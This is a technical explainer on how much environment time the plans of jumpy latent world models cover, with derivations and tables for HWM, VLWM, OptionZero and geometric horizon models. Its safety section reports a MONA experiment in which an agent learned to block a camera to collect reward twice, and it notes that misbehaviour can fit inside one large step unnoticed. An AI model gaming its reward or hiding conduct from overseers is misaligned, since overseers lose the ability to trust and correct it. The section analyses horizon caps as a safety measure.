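# How much real time a latent plan covers: decoding, probes, duration outputs and simulator replays

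## Latent plans, jumps and the time they cover

A latent plan is a sequence of internal states that an artificial agent predicts before it acts. The agent compresses what it observes into a vector of numbers, uses a learned model to predict how various actions would change that vector, and picks the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to its goal. In many recent designs, each prediction can jump ahead by a few actions or several hundred, so the number of predictions does not give the plan's length in seconds. There are four main ways to recover that length: turning the predicted vectors back into images, training a small second model to read elapsed time from them, building a world model that outputs durations, and timing the plan as it runs in a simulator. All four use ideas from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards.

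### From observations to a plan

In reinforcement learning, the environment is in state $s_t$ at time $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ according to a probability distribution $p(s' \mid s, a)$. Adding a reward for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, gives a Markov decision process. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call it the field's most commonly accepted formalism in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of agents that plan and learn at several timescales. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each transition is one environment step. For a robot that receives ten commands a second, a step lasts a tenth of a second.

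A robot with a camera receives images, not states. An encoder, usually a neural network, maps each image $o_t$ to a much shorter vector $z_t = E(o_t)$, the latent state. A predictor then takes a latent state and an action and outputs the latent state that should follow, $\hat z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t)$. Encoder and predictor together make up a latent world model. *FF-JEPA* (2026) gives a simple version of the planning problem that such a model can solve: encode the current image as $z_1$ and an image of the goal as $z_g$, then search for the $H$ actions whose predicted end state lies nearest to the goal,

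$$\hat a_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \left\| z_g - P(z_1, a_{1:H}) \right\|^2,$$

where $P(z_1, a_{1:H})$ stands for applying the predictor $H$ times, each time to its own last output. The planner is the procedure that does the searching. A common choice, the cross-entropy method, samples many action sequences at random, scores each one with the predictor, keeps the best few, samples new sequences that resemble them, and repeats.

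This objective does not include time. The omission is harmless if the predictor advances one step per action, because $H$ actions then take $H$ steps.

### One-step and jumpy models

To predict 1,000 steps ahead, a one-step model has to run 1,000 times on its own output. Its errors build up, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. According to *Leveraging Jumpy Models for Planning and Fast Learning in Robotic Domains* (Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues, 2023), planners that use one-step models therefore tended to plan only a short way ahead, often fewer than ten steps. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the state $K$ steps later in a single transition. The model takes the current state and a vector that describes a skill, which is a characteristic way of acting over those $K$ steps. The same vector also drives a low-level controller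 that produces the individual actions. Chaining $H$ predictions gives a plan that covers $H \cdot K$ steps.

A transition of this sort is a jump, and a model built from such transitions is a jumpy world model. The idea predates the recent robotics work. Gregor, Papamakarios and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder*, motivated it with the example of a trip abroad. People plan such a trip in stages, such as choosing a destination, buying a ticket, packing and going to the airport, which may be hours or months apart, rather than second by second.

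Designs set the length of a jump in different ways. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the length is constant. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which the length is random and follows a geometric distribution. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) presents a planner called HWM, in which an action encoder compresses a variable-length sequence of primitive actions into one vector, called a macro-action. The high-level model takes the macro-action and predicts the latent state at the end of the sequence, which serves as a waypoint. HWM then uses a second, one-step model to find the primitive actions that lead to the waypoint.

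Users can also choose the number of jumps for convenience. Ren, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *FlexiWorld*, trained one model on runs of actions of many lengths, so that the user can choose the length when planning. A plan of 100 actions takes 20 jumps with runs of five and 10 jumps with runs of ten, but it covers the same amount of time in the environment. On goals 50 and 100 steps away, the longer runs made the search about 1.3 times faster, with similar average success.

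### Options, and the duration that planners drop

Since the 1990s, reinforcement learning has had a formal account of actions that last more than one step. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a policy (a rule for choosing actions) together with a stopping rule and a set of states in which the option may start. In the paper's example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option can start only where there is a door, and it ends when the door is open. In general, an option ends after each step with probability $\beta(s)$, where $s$ is the state just reached. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step.

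An option's duration is therefore usually random. Sutton and colleagues illustrate options with a grid of four rooms, in which each move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in one of the other three directions otherwise. An option that heads for a doorway four cells away in a straight line arrives in four steps only if all four moves succeed, which happens about one time in five, and otherwise takes longer.

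If an agent chooses only among options and runs each until it stops, its choices form a semi-Markov decision process. This differs from the ordinary kind in that a decision may last for a variable time, and its transition kernel describes the next state and the duration jointly:

$$p(s', \tau \mid s, o).$$

This kernel gives the probability that option $o$, started in state $s$, ends in state $s'$ after exactly $\tau$ steps. For any plan made of options, the kernel contains all the information about timing.

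Planning methods seldom keep all of it. Sutton and colleagues' own planning model folds duration into the discount factor,

$$p^{o}_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p(s', k)\, \gamma^{k},$$

where $p(s', k)$ is the probability of ending in $s'$ after $k$ steps. That is enough to compare options by their expected discounted reward, but it mixes up delay and improbability. With $\gamma = 0.9$, certain arrival after ten steps gives about 0.35, and so does a 39% chance of arrival after one step. Summing over all end states separates the two if the option is sure to stop, but what remains is the average of $\gamma^{\tau}$, which is nearly blind to long durations. Consider an option that lasts 10 steps half the time and 1,000 steps the other half. Its mean duration is 505 steps, yet its average discount is that of an option that always lasts about 17.

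Many latent planners omit $\tau$. HWM's high-level model outputs the next waypoint without a duration, and its training loss measures only how far that prediction is from the true latent state. Gregor and colleagues trained their model on pairs of moments, with the gap between them drawn, for instance, uniformly between 1 and some maximum $D$, but wrote the transition as $p(z_{t_2} \mid z_{t_1})$, with no term for the gap. Other hierarchical models also omit durations. Klissarov and colleagues observe that lower levels of a hierarchy determine how long a high-level decision lasts, so durations "need not be modeled explicitly at that level". Omitting duration is right for a planner that only compares its last predicted state with a goal state, because it scores late and early arrivals equally.

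A model may encode information about duration even if it doesn't output one. Each of HWM's macro-actions summarises a run of actions as a vector, and the length of the run could affect that vector. Ren and colleagues include the length explicitly by adding a learned code for it to each macro-action. Whether the duration can be decoded from a given model has to be tested.

### Jumps, environment steps and seconds

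Three clocks run through any such plan, and it is easy to quote a figure from one as if it came from another. One counts jumps, another environment steps, and the last seconds. If jump $i$ covers $k_i$ environment steps and every step lasts $\Delta$ seconds, a plan of $H$ jumps covers

$$T = \Delta \sum_{i=1}^{H} k_i \ \text{seconds}.$$

For an agent that acts ten times a second, $\Delta = 0.1$.

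| Plan | Jumps | Environment steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five jumps of 10 steps | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Five jumps of 1,000 steps | 5 | 5,000 | 500 |
| One hundred single steps | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The two five-jump plans differ in duration by a factor of a hundred, and the plan with the most transitions is far from the longest. Multiplying the number of jumps by a typical duration works only if the durations are nearly equal. Options often have unequal durations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that an agent choosing among options may make its decisions at irregular intervals. In that case, getting the total requires adding up the individual durations.

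Converting steps to seconds requires the further assumption that the control rate is fixed. This holds for most simulated robots and for real robots whose controllers run at a steady rate. It fails for an agent whose step is one web request, since one request may take a few milliseconds and the next a minute. For such an agent, the length of a plan can only be stated accurately in environment steps until someone has measured the seconds. The time the planner spends computing is a separate quantity, and the speed-up that Ren and colleagues report applies only to that computing time.

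### Implied, predicted and executed span

The span of a plan is the time the whole plan covers, in environment steps or seconds. Three methods give a figure for it, and their results may differ.

The implied span follows from how the planner was built and trained. With $K = 10$ steps per jump, five jumps imply 50 steps. If jumps vary in length, the design may give only a range. For example, five jumps of 5 to 15 steps each imply 25 to 75 steps. The predicted span is the length that the model outputs for a particular plan, or that someone can read from its latent states. The executed span is how long the agent takes to carry out that plan.

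Suppose a robot arm makes a five-jump plan that implies a span of 5 seconds. A model that outputs durations might estimate 6 seconds, because one of the plan's movements was slow in the training data. The arm then fumbles its grip, tries again, and takes 9 seconds. The figures differ because the first comes from the design, the second from the model's estimate and the third from the actual run, so none of them is a mistake.

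The predicted span can differ from the executed one by chance alone, as in the four rooms. The search can also cause a mismatch. A planner that optimises over macro-actions can settle on vectors unlike any produced in training, and a duration read from such a vector is hard to trust. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports that HWM guards against this by using statistics from training to bound the search, since the scale of a macro-action is not known in advance. Agents may also cut a behaviour short. Sutton and colleagues let an agent compare, at every step, the value of continuing its current option with the value of switching to another, and showed that switching whenever it looks better can improve on the original plan. The durations that the planner assumed no longer apply to the improved behaviour.

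A plan can reach the goal before it ends. Ren and colleagues score a candidate plan by whichever of its predicted boundary states comes closest to the goal, so a plan may earn its score at step 60 even though it spans 100 steps.

### Replanning before the plan is over

Agents of this kind rarely carry out a whole plan. Most use receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control, in which the agent optimises a sequence of $h$ actions, executes the first $k \le h$, observes the result and plans again. In HWM's experiments with a real robot arm, both levels replanned at every step. Zhang and colleagues' agent chooses its action using only the first skill of the best plan it finds. In Ren and colleagues' system, the time between observations does not depend on the length of the jumps, so a longer jump does not delay the next observation.

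The span of a plan can be much longer than the time until the next replanning. An agent that makes the 500-second plan from the table and replans at every step acts on only the first tenth of a second and discards the rest. The plan still spans 500 seconds, because states predicted 500 seconds ahead helped select the current action. Frequent replanning therefore lets the agent respond to surprises without shortening the span of its plans.

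Replanning also makes executed span harder to measure, because a log of the agent's behaviour records the start of thousands of plans but the completion of perhaps none. To time a plan to its end, someone must hold it fixed while the agent carries it out. The measured time may then depend on whether a low-level controller can correct course between waypoints.

### Why the span matters for safety

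Some safety proposals try to limit how far ahead an agent optimises, because longer strategies leave more room for conduct its overseers would neither want nor notice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists a limited planning horizon among its possible measures, but warns that a naive version might produce agents incapable of long-term planning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which training optimises only the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In one test environment, a small grid world, an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice, and lengthening the optimisation horizon made it more likely to learn this trick. The paper counts the horizon in steps, each ending with a reward or a response from the environment, and cautions that a step can be large enough for misbehaviour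 to happen within it unnoticed. Jumps make this problem worse, because a cap of five jumps allows both a 5-second plan and a 500-second plan, and a planner with variable jumps can reach further without using more of them. To limit how far ahead an agent plans, the cap has to apply to environment steps or seconds, which someone must first be able to estimate. The *MONA* experiments support the worry about long horizons more than they support any particular cap, because the method restricts what the agent is rewarded for in training and does not limit the plans it searches through once it is running.

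## What a planner's design and training data reveal about jump length

The easiest way to estimate a plan's span is from the planner's settings and a description of its training data, without running an experiment. The estimate's precision depends on how the designers handled jump length. If they fixed it, multiplying it by the number of jumps gives the span. If they let the planner choose it as a number of actions, adding up those numbers gives the span in actions. If they let it vary without recording it, the settings give only an average or a range.

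### Fixed strides

HWM, the two-level planner introduced above, uses a fixed number of timesteps per jump, called the stride, in Diverse Maze, one of its three test settings. In this navigation task, a point mass moves through randomly generated mazes on an eight-by-eight grid, and the model receives an overhead image of the maze. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports training the high-level model on six waypoints, ten timesteps apart, picked from 60 timesteps of each recorded trajectory. On the easiest tasks, the planner searches over 25 jumps, so its plan spans 25 × 10 = 250 timesteps.

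Each timestep spans four ticks of the simulator's clock, because the agent holds each action for four ticks, a common technique called action repeat. The dataset's size shows that the paper counts held actions rather than ticks. The researchers ran 2,000 episodes of 100 steps in each of 25 mazes and report 5 million transitions, which is 2,000 × 25 × 100. Storing every tick separately would have given them 20 million. The plan's 250 timesteps therefore cover 1,000 ticks. If a tick lasted a hundredth of a second, for example, the plan would last 10 seconds, but a calculation that ignored action repeat would give 2.5 seconds.

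The harder tasks use more jumps. The last column of the table gives the horizon of the one-step planner that the paper compares with HWM.

| Diverse Maze task | Jumps | Implied span (timesteps) | Implied span (simulator ticks) | One-step planner's horizon (timesteps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 250 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Medium | 35 | 350 | 1,400 | 200 |
| Hard | 47 | 470 | 1,880 | 250 |

All three of HWM's plans are longer than any training episode, and the high-level model was trained on chains of only six jumps. Multiplying the number of jumps by ten still gives the time a prediction refers to, since each jump stands for ten timesteps wherever it occurs in the chain, but it doesn't show whether a prediction 470 timesteps ahead is accurate. A plan can also span more time than the trip needs, because the planner compares only the last predicted state with the goal. A plan for a short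 trip has to use up the remaining timesteps, perhaps by moving slowly.

Gregor and colleagues mention a 2018 model that used fixed jumps. It kept observations only at regular intervals and learned to predict each one from the last. They object that it discarded the information in the observations it skipped. HWM avoids part of this loss, because its macro-actions summarise all the actions between two waypoints even when the observations between them are skipped.

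A fixed stride gives a plan a known time span, and limited evidence suggests it may reduce performance only slightly. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added HWM's two-level scheme to LeWorldModel, a small one-step model, and called the result Hi-LeWM. They trained one version with randomly spaced waypoints and another with a waypoint every five steps. With goals 50 steps away, the random version succeeded in 46% of attempts and the fixed one in 42%. With goals 75 steps away, both succeeded in 20%. Four percentage points is only two episodes in a run of 50, so the comparison shows no clear advantage for either version.

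### Jumps that list their actions

A jump can vary in length and still have a known duration if the model receives every action that the jump covers. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Step*, built a model of this kind, the variable-length latent world model (VLWM). Its predictor $P$ takes the current latent state $z_t$ and a run of $k$ actions, and outputs the latent state $k$ steps later. Training minimises

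$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; k \sim p(k)} \left\| P(z_t, a_{t:t+k-1}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\bar{E}(o_{t+k})\big) \right\|_2^2 .$$

Training draws the run length $k$ from the distribution $p(k)$. A second encoder $\bar E$, typically a slowly updated copy of the main one, supplies the target. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ prevents training from lowering the loss by altering the target. If $k$ is always 1, the formula reduces to the usual one-step loss.

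The predictor is a transformer, a neural network that processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. Each action is one token, placed after the tokens for the most recent states, and the output at the last token is the predicted state. A jump of four actions adds four tokens to the input, so the number of action tokens is the length of the jump. Starting with a wide range of lengths made training unstable, so Du and colleagues began with $k = 1$ and raised the maximum to five in equal stages, drawing $k$ uniformly from the lengths allowed at each stage.

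To evaluate a candidate plan of $H$ actions, the planner splits it into chunks, $H = k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_M$, and makes one jump per chunk. Du and colleagues compare three schedules for choosing the chunks:

- a fixed schedule uses one chunk length throughout, selected for each task;
- a random schedule draws each length uniformly between 1 and the maximum, and clips the draws so that they add up to $H$;
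- a long-to-short schedule also draws lengths at random, but favours long chunks early in the plan and short ones near the end, to refine the prediction close to the final state.

In these experiments $H = 5$, and the planner can evaluate the same five actions in one jump, in two jumps of three and two, or in five single steps, so the schedule doesn't change the span. It can change how accurate the prediction is. On the longest version of a task in which an agent moves between two rooms, success ranged from 52% to 68% depending on the schedule.

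The model uses only every fifth frame, and each action token stands for the five environment actions between two of those frames, so a five-token plan covers 25 environment steps. The maximum chunk is also five tokens, so a single jump can cover the entire plan. Unlike the agents described earlier, this one executes all 25 steps before it replans.

The number of recorded steps between the start and the goal does not show how much time a plan covers. Du and colleagues took their goals from recorded trajectories, up to 100 steps after the starting point, and the plan covered 25 steps in every case. The number of recorded steps also does not show how long an agent needs to reach the goal. The agents had a budget of 50 environment steps, yet with the best schedule they reached 68% of the two-room goals that lay 100 steps along the recording, so the recorded behaviour evidently took more steps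 than necessary.

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested OptionZero, which also counts its actions, on 26 Atari games. It extends MuZero, a program that plays games by searching a tree of possible moves with a learned model. In each state, a network proposes one option, the longest run of most-likely actions whose joint probability stays above one half. If each of the next four actions has probability 0.8, the option contains three, because 0.8³ is 0.51 and 0.8⁴ is 0.41. The learned model jumps over the whole option in one transition. Huang and colleagues capped options at three actions in one version and six in another. With the higher cap, a path of ten transitions covers between 10 and 60 steps, and adding up the actions along the path gives the exact number. Jumps get longer where play is predictable, so their average length varies from game to game and moment to moment.

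OptionZero has to keep the step count because it maximises discounted reward, which requires multiplying the value of a state $l$ steps ahead by $\gamma^{l}$.

### How HWM loses track of duration

HWM's other two test settings are a real robot arm and a simulated task called Push-T. In neither does the planner work with a fixed stride or a list of actions. The duration disappears during training, which goes as follows:

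1. The researchers take a segment of a recorded trajectory and choose $N$ moments in it, $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_N$. The observations at those moments serve as waypoints.
2. An encoder turns each waypoint into a latent state $z_{t_i}$. Both levels of the planner use the same encoder, so the low level can aim directly at a state that the high level predicts.
3. The action encoder compresses the primitive actions between one waypoint and the next into a macro-action $l_i$. For the robot arm this vector has four numbers, whether the chunk contains three actions or thirty.
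4. The high-level model receives the waypoints and macro-actions up to that point and predicts the next waypoint. Training reduces the total error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \left\| \hat z_{t_{i+1}} - z_{t_{i+1}} \right\|_1 ,$$

where $\hat z$ marks a prediction and the bars denote the sum of absolute differences.

The gap $t_{i+1} - t_i$ determines which actions enter the chunk in step 3, and no later step uses it. Training encourages the macro-action to reflect the gap only as far as that improves the prediction. If a quick chunk and a slow one bring the arm to the same place, they could share a macro-action without making the prediction worse.

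Planning uses the same components without the recorded actions. HWM searches directly over $H$ macro-action vectors for the sequence that ends closest to the goal. The low-level planner then searches over $h$ primitive actions for a sequence that ends near the first predicted waypoint, and the agent executes the first $k$ of them before repeating both searches. Each macro-action in training corresponds to a chunk of recorded actions that can be counted, but those produced by the search have no such chunk. The remaining evidence of how much time they cover is the distribution of gaps in the training data.

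### The robot arm

The arm's training segments last between 0.33 and 4 seconds. Each contains three waypoints, with the middle one placed at random, which suggests that the other two are the ends of the segment. If so, two jumps span a segment, and HWM's plans for the arm also have two jumps. If segment lengths are spread evenly over the range, two jumps cover about 2.2 seconds on average and one jump covers about 1.1. These figures, like the Push-T figures below, are calculated from the published settings. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* does not state how much time its plans cover.

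A plan can cover more time than any training segment. If the middle waypoint falls near one end of a 4-second segment, one of the two jumps takes nearly 4 seconds and the other almost none. The search can combine two long macro-actions into a plan that spans nearly 8 seconds, although no training example contains such a pair. The design therefore supports an estimate of about two seconds and, for macro-actions that resemble those in the training data, an upper limit of about eight.

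In the paper's accuracy test, the high-level model predicted up to 2 seconds ahead in a single jump, while the low-level model needed up to 16 steps to cover the same time. The low-level model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the high-level model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds. The duration of each jump was known in this test because the conditions came from recorded data with timestamps.

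### Steps without a fixed length

The settings for the arm give a range in seconds, but there is no fixed conversion between seconds and steps because the researchers varied the frame rate during training. They used about 96 hours of video from DROID and 30 hours from RoboSet, two collections of robot-arm recordings. They sampled the DROID clips at 3 to 10 frames a second and the RoboSet clips at 1 to 5. An action is the change in the gripper's pose from one frame to the next, so it takes between 0.1 and 0.33 seconds in DROID and between 0.2 and 1 second in RoboSet. A chunk of ten DROID actions can last from one second to more than three.

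Using an average frame rate does not fix the conversion. With rates spread evenly from 3 to 10 frames a second, the mean is 6.5, which suggests 0.154 seconds per action. The mean interval between frames is actually 0.172 seconds, because the slow clips have disproportionately long gaps. Neither average is much use for estimating the duration of a particular chunk, which came from a clip with its own rate.

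The paper lists image features, arm poses and actions as the high-level model's inputs, but not the frame rate. The model could in principle infer the rate from how far the arm moves between frames, but a slow movement sampled at 3 frames a second can produce the same poses as a fast one sampled at 10. Gregor and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour should ideally not depend on the sampling rate where that rate is an arbitrary choice. As a model approaches that ideal, we can infer less about elapsed time from its step count.

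The training frame rates no longer apply on the real robot, because the controller completes each movement before it accepts the next command. The time per action therefore depends on how fast the arm moves.

### Four readings of a Push-T plan

In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The researchers trained the high-level model on segments of 25 to 70 timesteps, with lengths spread evenly, and chose five waypoints in each, which makes four jumps. If the waypoints include both ends, the average segment of 47.5 steps gives 47.5 / 4 ≈ 11.9 steps per jump. HWM uses five jumps for its most distant goals, which would span about 59 steps.

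The average jump length depends on whether the waypoints include both ends of the segment. HWM's general description puts the first waypoint at the start of the segment but lets the last one fall anywhere up to the end. If the other four waypoints were scattered at random over the rest of the segment, the average jump would be a fifth of a segment, or 9.5 steps, and the plan would span about 48 steps. The public code for *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* covers only Diverse Maze, so it doesn't show where the last waypoint falls in this case.

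The planner's schedule suggests a much longer span. HWM shortens its plans by one jump for every 25 environment steps that pass in an episode. If each dropped jump represents the time that has just passed, a jump lasts 25 steps and five jumps last 125. Dividing the distance to the goal by the number of jumps gives a shorter estimate. HWM uses two jumps for goals 25 steps away, four for 50 and five for 75, or 12.5, 12.5 and 15 steps per jump.

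| Basis for the estimate | Steps per jump | Span of five jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Training segments, last waypoint placed at random | 9.5 | 48 |
| Training segments, both ends used as waypoints | 11.9 | 59 |
| Distance to the farthest goals, divided by five | 15 | 75 |
| Schedule for shortening plans | 25 | 125 |

The extreme figures differ because the training segments show how much recorded time an average macro-action summarised, while the schedule shows how quickly the planner shortens its plans. That rate appears to depend on how often the planner replans. In Push-T the low-level model advances five frames per step, and the agent carries out five of these steps, or 25 environment steps, before it searches again. Each new search therefore has one jump fewer than the last. A jump can cover less time than the interval between searches, since the low-level planner can spend 25 steps pursuing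 a waypoint that the high-level model associates with a state 12 steps away.

The estimate of 59 better describes how far ahead the model predicts, so it is the figure to use for capping how far ahead the planner predicts. The goal distances support this estimate, but they are only a rough check because a recording may take longer than a plan needs. The estimate of 125 is closer to how long the agent would take to work through five waypoints at one per search, which makes it the better figure for predicting when the robot will finish.

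Even if the average plan covers 59 steps, individual plans may be far from that. A 70-step segment can contain one jump of 67 steps and three of a single step. If both ends are waypoints and the other three are placed at random, the standard deviation of a jump is about 10 steps, almost as large as its mean. The total length of five jumps drawn independently from the training data has a standard deviation of about 22 steps, so plans of 40 or 80 steps would not be unusual.

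### A disagreement about HWM's jumps

Du and colleagues write that HWM "relies on a fixed-length of action sequences during the evaluation", whereas VLWM allows lengths to vary. If that were right, most of this arithmetic would be unnecessary. But *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* states that its high level assumes no fixed horizon and that each transition may correspond to a low-level segment of variable length.

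Du and colleagues' description is correct for Diverse Maze, where the stride is always ten, and for the low-level planner, which searches over a fixed number of primitive actions in each task. It does not fit the high-level jumps in Push-T and on the arm, where macro-actions come from chunks of many lengths and have no stated length at evaluation. The paper uses $h$ for both the time a high-level jump covers and the low-level planner's horizon, which can cause confusion.

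The low-level planner's horizon can be longer or shorter than the average jump, so it can't be used to infer jump length. In Push-T the planner looks 25 steps ahead, about twice the average jump. On the arm it looks only two actions ahead, which is between 0.2 and 0.67 seconds at the DROID frame rates, while the average jump is 1.1 seconds.

### When the search leaves the training data

All the estimates for HWM assume that the macro-actions in a plan resemble those in the training data. They may not, because the planner selects macro-actions that bring the predicted final state close to the goal. On Push-T, five jumps of average length fall about 16 steps short of a goal 75 steps away, so the search may favor longer jumps. For a nearby goal, it may favor shorter ones. The training average is therefore a starting estimate that should be adjusted for the goal, but the settings are not enough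 to determine by how much.

The search can also choose vectors that no chunk of real actions would produce. Caselli and colleagues examined this in Hi-LeWM, on Push-T with goals 50 steps away. They measured the high-level model's squared error in predicting two successive waypoints, first with macro-actions encoded from recorded trajectories and then with macro-actions chosen by the search. With recorded macro-actions, the error was 0.081 at the first waypoint and 0.216 at the second. With searched ones, it was 0.347 and 0.011, so the predicted end point matched the target almost perfectly even though the intermediate state was badly off. Caselli and colleagues conclude that unconstrained search exploits the model, because it can use regions of the macro-action space that training never covered and only the final state affects the score.

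A vector from such a region has no typical duration. In Hi-LeWM's training data, four consecutive jumps cover at most 15 steps, so the average jump is at most 3.75 steps. That is 3.75 environment steps if a step is a single action, or about 19 if it is one of LeWorldModel's blocks of five. This limit applies only to chunks of recorded actions, not to a vector that corresponds to no chunk. HWM bounds its search with statistics from training, which keeps the vectors at a plausible scale, but bounds on the individual numbers in a vector still allow combinations that never occurred together.

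Caselli and colleagues' remedy would also help estimate how long a plan takes, though they did not design it for that. They stored sequences of macro-actions encoded from training trajectories and let the search try only small variations on them. Each stored macro-action comes from a training chunk of known length, so summing the lengths in the nearest stored sequence would give an estimate for the whole plan. How much a small variation changes the duration remains to be tested.

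They also trained a version that replaces each macro-action with the nearest entry in a codebook of 16 or 128 learned vectors. The search can then use only those vectors, and one pass through the training data would show how long the chunks assigned to each entry lasted. If an entry's chunks all took 4 or 5 steps, the length of its jump would be nearly fixed. If they included both 2-step and 12-step chunks, the length would be as uncertain as before.

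## Planners whose jumps have geometrically distributed durations

HWM's jump lengths depend on how its researchers divided the training data. Farebrother and colleagues instead draw the length of each jump from a distribution they choose. The planner's settings therefore determine the exact probability that a jump covers a given number of steps, such as 10 or 300. However, a predicted state does not include the number of steps taken to reach it.

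### The state at a random moment

Suppose an agent starts in state $s_0$, takes action $a_0$ and then follows a policy $\pi$. After every step, a biased coin stops the clock with probability $1-\beta$ and lets it run on with probability $\beta$. For the clock to stop at step $k$, it has to run on $k-1$ times and then stop, so the halting time $T$ has a geometric distribution:

$$P(T = k) = (1-\beta)\,\beta^{k-1}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

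The probability that the agent is in state $s$ at the moment the clock stops is

$$m^{\pi}_{\beta}(s \mid s_0, a_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} P(T=k)\,P(S_k = s) = (1-\beta)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \beta^{k-1} P(S_k = s),$$

where $S_k$ is the state after $k$ steps. This distribution over states is the policy's successor measure. The right-hand side is its usual definition, a count of expected visits to $s$ in which later visits weigh less. The middle expression shows that a sample from it is simply the state at time $T$. (With continuous states, densities replace the probabilities.) The coin is a mathematical device, and the real agent carries on regardless.

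A geometric horizon model is a neural network that samples future states at a geometrically distributed time $T$. Farebrother and colleagues' version takes a state, an action, a description of the policy and a value of $\beta$, and returns one possible state at time $T$. Each call to the network is one jump. Their model predicts environment states, and they leave learned latent spaces to future work, but the arithmetic of $T$ is the same for both.

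The mean of $T$ is $1/(1-\beta)$. A jump lasts more than $k$ steps with probability $\beta^k$, so the 95th percentile is the smallest $k$ for which $\beta^k \le 0.05$.

| $\beta$ | Mean (steps) | Standard deviation | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 19.5 | 14 | 59 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49.5 | 35 | 149 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.5 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 199.5 | 139 | 598 |

Farebrother and colleagues say they plan with $\beta$ between 0.98 and 0.99, though their listed settings include jumps with means from 20 to 200 steps. At any $\beta$ above zero, the standard deviation of the jump length is slightly smaller than the mean, and the most likely length is one step. At $\beta = 0.99$, about one jump in ten covers 10 steps or fewer.

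The search cannot lengthen these jumps the way HWM's search can by favouring long macro-actions. The jump duration $T$ is independent of the policy and of everything that happens during the jump, so the distribution in the table holds whichever policies the planner selects. That distribution is for an ideal model, however. A trained network may under-represent the longest jumps, which is worth checking against real rollouts.

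### Training without a clock

Janner, Mordatch and Levine introduced the first generative models of this kind, which they called γ-models, in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (2020). They built on Dayan's (1993) successor representation, a table of expected discounted visits that is practical only when there are few enough states to list.

Their training method needs only single recorded transitions. From state $s$ and action $a$, the recording shows the next state $s'$. With probability $1-\beta$ the training target is $s'$ itself. Otherwise the target is a sample from the model's own prediction, starting from $s'$ and the action $a'$ that the policy would take there. At the optimum the model satisfies

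$$m^{\pi}_{\beta}(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\beta)\,P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\!\left[m^{\pi}_{\beta}(\cdot \mid s',a')\right],$$

which is the coin toss written as a recursion. The long horizon builds up through repeated use of this rule, and no training example ever contains a value of $T$.

In *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition*, Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues (2022) describe a direct alternative to the recursive method, which is to draw $T$, run the policy for $T$ steps and train the model on the state it reaches. $T$ is then known for every example and could be stored. But this method suits data collected by the policy being modelled, and correcting for data from other policies can make the updates biased or erratic. Farebrother and colleagues, who wanted one model to cover many policies, train theirs with a descendant of the recursive method.

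Janner and colleagues argue that decisions do not require the missing timestep, though they acknowledge that its absence looks like a limitation. The expected discounted reward of a policy is the average reward over sampled states, divided by $1-\beta$. How often the model samples each moment already accounts for discounting, so the calculation doesn't need a timestep. The argument is sound for a planner that maximises discounted reward, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know when the agent will arrive.

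### Adding up several jumps

A plan chains $n$ jumps, each starting from the state in which the last one ended. Suppose that all of them use the same $\beta$. For the total to be exactly $t$ steps, the last jump must end at step $t$, and the other $n-1$ endings can fall on any of the first $t-1$ steps. There are $\binom{t-1}{n-1}$ ways to place them. Each way involves $n$ stops and $t-n$ continuations, so

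$$P(T_1 + \dots + T_n = t) = \binom{t-1}{n-1}(1-\beta)^n\,\beta^{\,t-n}, \qquad t \ge n.$$

The total duration of $n$ jumps follows a negative binomial distribution, which Janner and colleagues also use for chained jumps. Its mean is $n/(1-\beta)$ and its variance is $n\beta/(1-\beta)^2$. Five jumps with $\beta = 0.99$ have a mean total of 500 steps and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{49{,}500} \approx 222$. The total falls between roughly 200 and 910 steps 90% of the time, which is about 20 to 90 seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second.

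The standard deviation of a single jump at 0.99 is nearly 100% of its mean, and for five jumps it is 44%. In general, the relative spread shrinks with the square root of the number of jumps. When the jumps differ in $\beta$, their means and variances still add up, and a jump with mean $\mu$ has variance $\mu(\mu-1)$. Applied to the settings that Farebrother and colleagues publish, this gives the time from the start of a plan to its last sampled state:

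| Task and type of policy | Mean jump lengths | Mean total (steps) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, most policies | 50, 50, 100, 100, 200 | 500 | 254 |
| Maze, hierarchical policies | 24 jumps of 25 | 600 | 120 |
| Four cubes, most policies | 20, 20, 20, 20, 80 | 160 | 89 |
| Four cubes, hierarchical policies | 7 jumps of 25 | 175 | 65 |

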